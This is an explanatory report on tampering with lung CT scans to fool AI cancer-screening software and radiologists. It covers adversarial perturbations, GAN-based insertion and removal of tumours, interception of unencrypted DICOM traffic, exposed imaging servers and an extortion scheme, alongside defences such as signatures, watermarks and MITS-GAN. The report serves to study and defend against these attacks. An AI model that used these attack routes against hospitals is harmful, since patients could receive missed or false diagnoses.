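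### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a hospital checks every scan with a detector that flags 95% of altered scans (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of genuine ones (its specificity). Suppose also that one scan in 100,000 is altered, a rate chosen only for illustration because nobody knows the true one.

Ten million scans would then include 100 altered ones, of which the detector would flag 95. It would also flag 1% of the 9,999,900 genuine scans, or 99,999. Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms would be real, about one in 1,050. In general, if π is the share of scans that are altered, the share of alarms that are real is

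sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table shows what changes the result most:

| Scans checked | Share altered | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 99% | 1 in 1,050 |
| All scans, unfamiliar generator | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 99% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All scans, far fewer false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 99.99% | 1 in 12 |
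| Scans under some suspicion | 1 in 100 | 95% | 99% | 1 in 2 |
| Scans under strong suspicion | 1 in 10 | 95% | 99% | 9 in 10 |

For routine use, false alarms matter more than missed edits. A programme with a million scans a year would have to investigate about 10,000 alarms to find nine or ten altered scans, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because an unusual reconstruction kernel or a metal implant that triggered it once would trigger it again. A cryptographic signature avoids the problem because it shows whether the file has changed, whatever the image looks like.

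A specificity of 99.99% would make routine checks more practical, but current collections of scans are far too small to demonstrate it. To be 95% confident that a detector raises no more than one false alarm per 10,000 genuine scans, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 genuine scans without a false alarm. The test set used by Zingarini and colleagues had 150 patients.

The same software is much more useful for targeted checks. A hospital might run it after a break-in, when a nodule has vanished since the previous scan, or when an insurer disputes a claim. With these error rates, an alarm makes the odds that a scan was altered 95 times higher, which is decisive if there was already reasonable suspicion.

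A negative result is harder to interpret because the detector's sensitivity depends on which generator the attacker used, and the hospital wouldn't know that. If one suspect scan in ten is altered, a negative result from a detector with 95% sensitivity lowers the chance of tampering from 10% to about 0.6%. With 37.8% sensitivity, as Xception had in its worst test, the chance would still be 6.5%.

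## Would a radiologist notice the manipulation or correct the model?

A radiologist can overrule a model fooled by an invisible perturbation, because the tumour is still visible in the scan. If the attacker erases the tumour, the radiologist can't see it either, unless the attacker altered only the copy sent to the software and the radiologist still has the original. Experiments suggest that radiologists fail to recognise many generated images even when they are looking for them, and that wrong advice from software can make them overlook cancers they would otherwise have found. Most of these experiments used X-rays or mammograms, so they are only a rough guide to lung CT.

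### Can radiologists tell that an image is fake?

Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half real and half generated, according to the Radiological Society of North America's statement *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). GPT-4o produced one set of fakes, which covered several parts of the body, and RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, produced the other.

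The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the GPT-4o set without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) had become suspicious and identified AI-generated images (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*). With so few readers, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%.

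Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, their mean accuracy was 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o set and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set. Accuracy did not correlate with years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. Four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) scored between 57% and 85% on the GPT-4o set and 52% and 89% on the RoentGen set. GPT-4o misclassified some of the images it had generated.

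The radiologists diagnosed both real and fake X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to a summary in JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal. The fakes therefore showed the intended disease as clearly as real images did.

Wholly generated X-rays contain clues that a local edit in a CT scan would not. RSNA lists overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical. Adding or removing one nodule leaves the patient's own bones and almost all of the lungs unchanged, and the radiologist has to find the altered region among hundreds of slices. However, an edit in a CT scan has to look right from every direction, so a poor generator is more likely to leave visible errors. The 75% accuracy therefore doesn't show how often radiologists would detect CT tampering, and the true rate may well be lower.

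Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, came closer to testing an edit. They used two newer image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to produce chest X-rays showing one of four diseases. The generators worked from a written description, either alone or with a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists then judged 1,600 images, 320 of them genuine.

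The radiologists detected 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the genuine images fake. If half the images had been genuine, as in the study by Tordjman and colleagues, their accuracy would have been about 74% with the text-only fakes and 63% with the X-ray-based ones. The generators still redrew the whole image, so a small edit could leave even fewer clues. Radiologists who examined the repaired cubes of lung tissue in the Sybil audit were 57% accurate.

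A 7.6% false-alarm rate would also be a problem in practice, because a radiologist who judged every scan this way would suspect about one genuine scan in 13.

An older experiment tested added and removed lesions directly, but in mammograms. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) call their images "adversarial", but they made them with a GAN that inserted or removed cancerous tissue. The edits changed a breast-cancer model's answer on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly, including 42 of 44 removals and 209 of 319 insertions.

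Five breast radiologists judged whether each mammogram in a mix of genuine and edited images was real. They then studied 100 pairs of original and edited images, each with a third image showing the difference, and judged a new set. The table gives the share of images each radiologist labelled correctly.

| Reader's experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Genuine images, before training | Genuine images, after training |
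|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly benefited from the training. The one with 13 years' experience found more fakes but also rejected more genuine images, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious rather than better at judging the images. The least experienced reader could barely distinguish fake from genuine images before training and did worse than guessing afterwards. Zhou and colleagues conclude that education is promising, but these results only weakly support a short course of examples. The researchers also didn't ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many patients the readers would have misdiagnosed.

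The radiologists in all these experiments were explicitly judging whether images were real, except in the first part of the one by Tordjman and colleagues. In ordinary work they look for disease, and can overlook something much stranger than a slight seam. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists didn't report it.

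### Will the radiologist overrule a fooled model?

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch an invisible perturbation, because the model's answer won't match what the image shows. They didn't test this, and no one appears to have published an experiment in which radiologists saw the output of a lung-CT model under such an attack. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary software errors and of deliberately wrong advice.

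In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without software, then again six weeks later with a commercial product. The product missed a cancer in 14 cases. The readers' median sensitivity on these cases fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze less often on these cases. Remembering the images from the first round should have helped the readers, so it can't easily explain the drop.

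False alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 healthy cases where the software had marked something suspicious, the share of correct normal readings rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores from the software may have reassured the readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when unaided. Only two did so with the software, which gave three areas scores of 10% to 35%. An attacker would aim for a high score, which could have a different effect.

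Wrong advice can do more damage when it gives a complete assessment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience gave some protection against bad advice, although it hadn't helped radiologists recognise fake X-rays.

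A radiologist can also read the image correctly and still act on the software's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, found that they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong risk estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. In lung screening, the equivalent would be a radiologist who describes a suspicious nodule accurately but postpones the next scan because an attacked risk model gives a low score.

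*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a lung-cancer pilot with chest X-rays. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* reports that the radiologists in the pilot raised more false alarms when the software was wrong. This conflicts with the mammography result for false alarms. The way the software presents its findings may partly explain this. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that physicians may rely too much on the software when it points to a specific area of an X-ray.

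Studies of chest CT show that radiologists reject many of the marks made by nodule-detection software but accept some false ones. In *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT*, expert readers accepted 104 of 1,862 marks as nodules that needed follow-up. But *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of CT screening, found that radiologists who used such software while reading scans consistently had higher sensitivity and lower specificity. For nodules that required action, sensitivity rose by 5 to 13 percentage points and specificity fell by 3 to 6.

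Radiologists also notice some of the software's misses. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers reported that the software had marked the most concerning nodule in 89% of the cancer cases in an American study and 75% in a Japanese one, and had missed it in the rest. Radiologists can therefore correct the model on screening CT, but these figures exclude any nodule that both the reader and the software missed.

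Radiologists could find an attack easier to correct than an ordinary error. The cancers that software misses are usually subtle ones that people also find difficult, whereas a perturbation could hide a large, obvious tumour from the model. But radiologists may trust a product that has been reliable for years more than one that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

### How much protection is left when the software is wrong?

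The best protection against an invisible perturbation is for radiologists to read the scan first without the software, as the German rule requires, although they could still change their minds after seeing the software's result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests documenting the radiologist's impression before that result appears, which would leave a record of any finding later dropped from the report.

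Suppose the mammography figures from Taib and colleagues applied to 100 lung cancers that a perturbation hid from the model. Radiologists who read the scans first and kept to their findings would detect 71, and those who saw the software's result from the start (concurrent reading) would detect 39. Triage would detect none, because nobody would read those scans. Both groups of radiologists could do much better on real lung CT, especially if the tumours were large, but triage would still detect none.

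Many scans could go unread if radiologists skipped those that software classified as negative. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software correctly classified 489 of 990 LDCT scans as negative, which could have reduced the reading workload by 49%. It missed or underrated the findings in another 29 scans, though none of these involved a cancer that doctors treated during the study. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, the software classified 507 of 779 scans as negative, including 11 that radiologists had classified as positive. These error rates look acceptable for ordinary screening, but they don't limit what an attacker could do, because a successful perturbation would move a chosen patient's scan into the unread group.

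A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the model ruled out. If they read 5%, a single altered scan would have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. If someone altered 50 scans, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. Sampling would work against perturbations but do little against well-made removals.

An attack that causes false alarms has less effect on triage, since flagged scans go to a radiologist anyway, but it could still lead to unnecessary follow-up. According to AuntMinnie, in a randomised trial of 911 adults who had LDCT at a hospital in Seoul, radiologists using AI software found nodules in 52.9% of people, compared with 32.6% without it. Radiologists using the software also recommended more follow-up scans, but no one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up, according to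 ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026). Nobody tampered with these scans, and some of the extra nodules were probably real, but the trial shows that the software's marks can change patients' care.

### Earlier scans, follow-up scans and biopsies

An earlier scan can expose a removal that looks convincing on its own, because a solid tumour should not vanish without treatment. The earlier scan is more useful if the tumour grew slowly. If an attacker erases a 12 mm cancer whose volume doubles every 150 days, it would have been about 6.8 mm wide a year earlier, large enough for a radiologist to have recorded it. With a doubling time of 60 days, it would have been only about 2.9 mm wide, and the earlier report might not mention it. A patient's first screening scan may have nothing to compare it with, and an attacker with access to the PACS might alter the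 old scans as well.

Comparison images helped radiologists spot fakes in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. When a radiologist had missed a fake based on a real X-ray, the researchers showed it again beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for one generator and 84.4% for the other. They knew that one image in each pair was fake, so guessing would have given 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised only about 58% and 69% of the fakes. The genuine X-ray came from a different patient. A patient's own earlier CT should be more useful because it shows whether the nodule was there before, but researchers don't appear to have tested this with edited scans.

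Earlier scans help much less against an injected nodule, since real cancers also appear where there was nothing before. A new scan would usually expose the error, because the false nodule would be missing unless the attacker altered that scan too. But the radiologist might conclude that an infection had cleared up, in which case the patient would get the right result and the hospital would never learn of the attack. A biopsy guided by new CT images should also show that there is nothing to sample.

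A patient could be harmed before the error is found, through anxiety, extra radiation or an unnecessary procedure. CT-GAN's injected nodules convinced radiologists that some patients needed immediate surgery or biopsy, and surgery carries risks even in a well-run programme. In Stockholm PLUS, one patient developed an abnormal heart rhythm after an operation and another needed a second operation for an air leak. Both had lung cancer, but someone with an injected nodule would face the same risks with no tumour to remove.

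A removed tumour is more dangerous than an added one because a normal result doesn't lead to a biopsy or an early repeat scan. If the next scan is a year away, a 12 mm cancer whose volume doubles every 150 days would grow to about 21 mm wide and more than five times its original volume. The new scan would show the cancer unless the attacker erased it again, but the patient would have lost a year of treatment.

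## Could an attacker reach real scans, and can verification stop it?

An attacker could plausibly reach scans inside a hospital, but there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone altering one to change a patient's diagnosis. If the scanner added a digital signature to each scan, the hospital could detect almost any later change to the file, including an erased tumour or an invisible perturbation. The DICOM standard supports such signatures, but there is little evidence that hospitals use them.

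### A test inside a hospital

With the hospital's full permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether someone could intercept and alter CT scans as they crossed a working radiology network from the scanner to the people who read them. They scanned a medical dummy to avoid putting a patient's diagnosis at risk, and captured the images in transit.

The scanner sent one copy of the images unencrypted to an internal web viewer and another to the PACS over TLS, the standard method of encrypting network traffic. The researchers could read the image data in both copies, even though the second was sent over TLS. Hospitals that believe their scans are encrypted therefore need to confirm it.

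The test involved a single hospital and took place before the paper appeared in 2019. But the hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Many hospitals have old scanners and databases that can't handle encryption. Others assume they don't need encryption because their PACS isn't directly connected to the internet.

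### How many imaging servers can strangers reach?

Some imaging systems are directly connected to the internet. In the most careful recent count, *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues scanned the internet in January 2026 for systems that respond to DICOM requests and found 6,646. They discarded 2,625 as probable honeypots (decoys that record what intruders do) or other false positives. Of the remaining 4,021, only 42 refused a connection from a stranger. The other 3,979 accepted one without a password or encryption, and 1,551 of them ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

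In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Huq and Alves describe finding 3,627 exposed servers in November and December 2025, a third of them in the United States. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, though others may have used encryption on a different port. The count may still include some decoys, because it lists 526 servers running OsiriX, a program for viewing scans, while Yaben and colleagues list none among the products they identified and learned of 147 decoys imitating it. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 exposed systems in the UK on the standard DICOM port alone.

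These figures don't show how many hospitals have scans that an attacker could alter. Yaben and colleagues could link only five of the addresses to hospitals, along with several clinics, although their method of identifying owners misses many. For ethical reasons, they only checked that each server responded to a harmless test command, so they don't know how many would have let them read or replace a scan. About half of the services they found in January were unreachable by April, probably because many were temporary or had changed address.

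There are still reasons to think that many of these servers hold real patients' data. An earlier study by Yazdanmehr, cited by Yaben and colleagues, did query the servers it found and counted more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 of them. Default settings explain part of the problem. Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two viewers on their own computers, and none required a password for DICOM connections. Any client that connected could use every DICOM operation, including storing files as well as retrieving them.

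The researchers also ran two honeypots for 324 days to see what intruders look for. After they removed unrelated traffic, 4,998 of 23,405 recorded sessions remained. In these, three sources made 15 requests for the entire list of patients. Twelve came from an academic institution that says it scans only for harmless purposes. The requests are evidence of interest in patient data, not in tampering. The honeypots were also easy to recognise and contained only fake records, so a skilled attacker would have had little reason to stay.

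Systems on internal networks are a concern as well as exposed servers, because a staff member may already have legitimate access to them. The hospital in Mirsky and colleagues' test had its PACS on an internal network.

### Has anyone tampered with a patient's scan?

No real-world attack appears to have been publicly confirmed. Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, an article about an experiment with altered mammograms, says that such attacks are not known to have happened outside research. The OECD's incident monitor lists *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), but that entry describes the experiment with generated X-rays covered in the previous section.

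One website, AI Security Wire, says an attacker used adversarial perturbations to make screening software misclassify an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays at a British hospital trust over about six weeks. It doesn't name the trust or the software company. The case can't count as confirmed without a statement from the trust or one of the regulators the website says were notified.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A doctor who finds a large tumour a year after a normal scan is more likely to suspect a missed diagnosis or a fast-growing cancer than an altered file. If the hospital doesn't digitally sign its scans, it has no simple way to check. Attacks meant to disrupt a hospital or extort money are much easier to notice.

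### Who would gain from it?

The best-known argument that such attacks are likely is that people could profit from them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out that fraud is already widespread in American healthcare and by one estimate cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies. The researchers expected insurers to respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they pay. Anyone who could secretly change the algorithm's answer could then change the payment. Drug companies might have a similar motive if regulators let software judge from scans whether a treatment works.

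A fraudster could simply submit another patient's scan. But medical images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for images already used in another claim. An adversarial perturbation would pass both checks because it leaves the patient's anatomy unchanged. It would also be hard to prove in a borderline case, where honest experts disagree about the diagnosis.

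*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), the follow-up article in *Science*, put less emphasis on images. Finlayson explained why in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). Insurers were already using machine learning to process claims, and doctors were adjusting their billing codes in response, but he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve anything. He therefore called attacks on imaging hypothetical. He also thought doctors would hesitate to submit an obviously false image but might be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several real ones. Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of the article's authors worked, noted that adversarial examples had so far had little impact outside research.

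Finlayson didn't think anyone was particularly likely to hack diagnostic software to injure a patient. He compared it to hacking pacemakers, which researchers had shown was possible more than a decade earlier but few people seemed motivated to do. A related objection is that someone with access to a hospital's systems has easier ways to cause harm, such as changing the written report, deleting the scan or locking the archive and demanding a ransom. Attackers have often chosen disruption. According to Yaben and colleagues, ransomware attacks in 2024 forced American hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances.

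This objection is strong against adversarial perturbations. Changing the report to say that the lungs are clear has much the same effect on the patient as fooling the software, and it doesn't require an intruder to build a substitute model or guess how the product processes a scan. In both cases the tumour remains visible to anyone who opens the image.

It is weaker against generated edits, because anyone who checks the scan can expose a false report, but a false scan can mislead anyone who looks at it later, including a surgeon planning an operation or a court expert. Some schemes also depend on altered images. Mirsky and colleagues describe an extortionist who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones, so the hospital would have to doubt every scan in its archive.

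Insurance fraud may be the most realistic case because it doesn't require breaking into the hospital's network. Patients can often get a copy of their own scan. In an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, Mirsky says that someone could alter that copy and submit it with a claim. Encrypting the network wouldn't stop this, but a signature that the insurer could check would.

### From the scanner to the model

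A digital signature starts with a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents of a file. A common type is 256 bits long, whatever the file's size. Changing one voxel by 1 HU changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Let m be the scan and H(m) its hash. The scanner holds a private key, k, which it keeps secret, and uses it to compute the signature:

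s = Sign(k, H(m))

The matching public key, K, lets anyone check the signature but not create one. A certificate, issued by an organisation that the hospital trusts, confirms that K belongs to that scanner. The process then has four steps:

1. The scanner reconstructs the image, computes the hash and signs it.
2. It stores the signature inside the DICOM file and sends the file to the PACS.
3. The screening software receives a copy, m′, and computes H(m′) for itself.
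4. The software uses K to check whether s is a valid signature for H(m′). If it is, the model analyses the scan. If it isn't, the software stops and alerts the staff.

The screening software has to check the scan's signature on its own computer, immediately before the model runs. If only the PACS checks the signature, someone could still alter the copy on its way to the software. The radiologist's viewing program needs to check its own copy too.

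The check would fail whether an attacker erased a 12 mm tumour or changed every voxel by 5.6 HU, even if the forensic detectors and radiologists in the earlier sections noticed nothing. A better generator would not help, because even a perfectly realistic edit changes the hash.

The check takes little computing time and does not reduce image quality. A scan with 157 million voxels, stored at two bytes each, is about 314 MB, which an ordinary computer can hash in roughly a second. The signature adds very little to the file size.

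### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. The table shows where a valid signature doesn't prove that the scan is genuine.

| What happens | Result of the check | Is the scan misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the scan in the PACS | Fails | Yes |
| The hospital compresses or resamples the scan | Fails | No |
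| Someone removes the signature | No signature to check | Possibly |
| Someone substitutes another patient's signed scan | Passes, unless the signature covers the patient's identity | Yes |
| Malicious software alters the scan before the scanner signs it | Passes | Yes |
| Malicious software alters the scan in memory after the check | Passes | Yes |

Signatures give little protection to a hospital that accepts unsigned scans, because an attacker who alters a scan can also delete the signature that would have revealed the change. But rejecting unsigned scans would exclude every scan from an older machine or from a clinic that doesn't sign. The hospital could sign its archive now, but this would only protect those scans from later changes. A scan that someone had already altered would get a valid signature.

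A CT series usually consists of many image files. If the scanner signs each slice separately, an attacker can delete some of them without invalidating the signatures on the rest. The scanner therefore also needs to sign a list of all the slices in the series.

Legitimate processing causes the biggest practical problem for signatures. Hospitals compress scans, convert them for other systems, remove names for research and correct mistakes in patients' details. Any of these steps invalidates a signature that covers the changed data. If 1% of a million scans a year reached the screening software after such a step, the software would reject 10,000 genuine scans, as many as a forensic detector with 99% specificity would flag by mistake. Signatures avoid these false alarms only if the hospital keeps track of its own changes.

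One solution is for each system that changes a scan to check the incoming signature, make the change and sign the new version with its own key. The new file also includes the hash of the old one, so staff can trace it back to the scanner. Resampling inside the screening software doesn't need a new signature, because it happens after the signature check.

Each additional system that can sign is another one an attacker can take over. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If only the scanner signs, the chance that an attacker controls a valid key is 1%. If four systems sign, it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

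An attacker can also target the scanner itself. A PC, typically running Windows, controls the scanner and sends out its images. Mirsky and colleagues note that scanners rarely receive software updates, and that the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed security flaws in a line of Philips CT scanners in 2018. If malicious software on the PC changes the image before the hash is computed, the scanner will sign the false image. Keeping the private key in a secure chip stops an attacker from copying the key, but not from having the chip sign a false scan. The hospital would then depend on the other checks described earlier, such as comparison with a previous scan.

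A failed signature check doesn't restore the original image, so the hospital needs an untouched copy stored elsewhere or has to scan the patient again. An attacker who can't forge a signature could still damage many files and make the screening software unusable for a time. Unlike a removed tumour, this would be obvious, and the hospital could respond. Signatures would also weaken the extortion scheme, because staff could search the archive for altered scans themselves.

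### Encryption, watermarks and scans altered in advance

TLS encrypts a scan while it moves between two computers. When properly configured, it also detects changes on the way and confirms the identity of the computer at the other end. It would have prevented the interception in the hospital test. However, the receiving computer decrypts the file, so TLS doesn't protect a scan in the PACS from someone who has broken into that system. A hospital also needs digital signatures, which reveal changes to the image but leave it readable.

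A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself, and tampering disturbs it. The disturbance can show where the image was changed, which an ordinary signature can't do. The watermark also stays with the image if another program discards the signature. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device or product that used watermarks, and suggested this may be because watermarks add noise to the image.

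The amount of noise a watermark adds depends on its design. A simple watermark might store a secret pattern in the last binary digit of each voxel, which would change about half of the voxels by 1 HU. That is negligible beside the 30 HU of noise assumed in the earlier examples. But such a fragile watermark, like a signature, fails after ordinary compression. A watermark strong enough to survive compression has to change the image more, and may also survive a small malicious edit.

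Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues (2024), in *MITS-GAN*, propose changing scans in advance so that a later attempt to add or remove a tumour goes visibly wrong. A network G takes a slice x and some random noise δ and produces a protected slice that should look like the original. During training, the researchers pass that slice to a fixed copy of CT-GAN, called M here, which edits a small square. They train G to increase

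E[(M(G(x, δ)) − G(x, δ))²]

which is the average squared difference between the protected slice before and after CT-GAN edits it. As in any GAN, a discriminator pushes G to keep its output realistic. In effect, this is an adversarial perturbation aimed at the attacker's generator.

Pasqualino and colleagues used 80% of the LUNA16 scans for training and 20% for testing. They measured similarity to the original image with SSIM, where 1 means identical. In the square that CT-GAN edits, images protected by MITS-GAN scored 0.992 before the edit and 0.740 after it. With TAFIM, an earlier method designed for photographs of faces, the scores were 0.972 and 0.866. CT-GAN therefore did more visible damage to images protected by MITS-GAN, but the researchers didn't ask radiologists whether they would notice the damage.

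The protection also changes every genuine scan. Across the whole image, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of similarity, was 27.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the maximum brightness. The paper doesn't give the HU range it used, but on a range of 1,400 HU the error would be about 56 HU, nearly twice the assumed scan noise. The high SSIM suggests that much of the error may be a change in overall brightness rather than visible grain. A brightness change could still affect software such as AVIEW, which uses HU thresholds to outline nodules. Pasqualino and colleagues call the protection's changes imperceptible, but they didn't test whether these changes affect a radiologist's diagnosis or a nodule detector's output.

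A more basic weakness of MITS-GAN as a defence is that the researchers trained and tested it only against CT-GAN, so its pattern may not disrupt a diffusion model. An attacker could also try to smooth the pattern away before editing the scan. The method does not address perturbations aimed at the screening model, and the researchers leave hospital trials to future work.

| Measure | Change on the network | Change in the PACS | Change to the image |
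|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Prevents or detects it | No protection | None |
| Digital signature | Detects it | Detects it | None |
| Watermark | Detects it if the signal is disturbed | Detects it if the signal is disturbed | Slight noise, depending on the design |
| MITS-GAN | Makes CT-GAN's edits more visible | Makes CT-GAN's edits more visible | About 4% of maximum brightness |

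None of the four protections helps if the attacker alters the scan before the protection is in place. MITS-GAN leaves scans unprotected the longest, because Pasqualino and colleagues suggest applying it in the background some time after the scan is taken.

### Why hospitals rarely sign their scans

Signatures seem the best of these options. Some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen one in use inside a PACS. In Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses*, Mirsky attributes the attack's success to the lack of signatures and encryption. That evidence is from 2019, and there doesn't seem to be a recent survey of how many hospitals sign their scans. Almost no exposed servers used encryption in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that progress has been slow, but those servers are probably among the worst managed.

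Signing works only if the scanner creates the signature, the PACS preserves it, and both the viewer and the screening software check it. No single company controls all of these, and none benefits much from acting alone. Finlayson and colleagues predicted in 2018 that checking images throughout this process would be extremely costly and difficult. They illustrated how slowly hospitals change by noting that most American hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes in 2013.

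Warnings haven't helped much either. When Yaben and colleagues told software companies about the exposed servers, most were resistant or sceptical, and some blamed their customers for setting up the products badly. In a new scan after the warnings, fewer than 5% of the observed changes meaningfully improved security.

### What the law requires

Yaben and colleagues argue that the exposed servers violate HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Both require safeguards for patient data. This is their interpretation, not a regulator's finding, and they didn't check whether each server held patient data. They also found 85 servers running uncertified software in medical settings.

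Rules for medical devices apply to manufacturers. Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for connected devices to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components. The Food and Drug Administration also issues guidance, which isn't legally binding. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices verify the integrity of incoming data, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider.

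The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security when they develop software. They must also specify the security measures a hospital needs to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access. None of these rules specifically requires a scanner to sign its images.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with attacks on models more directly, though as of October 2026 its duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their output, and covers inputs designed to make a model err. An adversarial perturbation clearly fits that description. A scan with a tumour removed fits less well, because the model hasn't misread the image. The model's manufacturer could address this kind of tampering by rejecting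 scans without a valid signature, but only if the hospital's scanners sign them.
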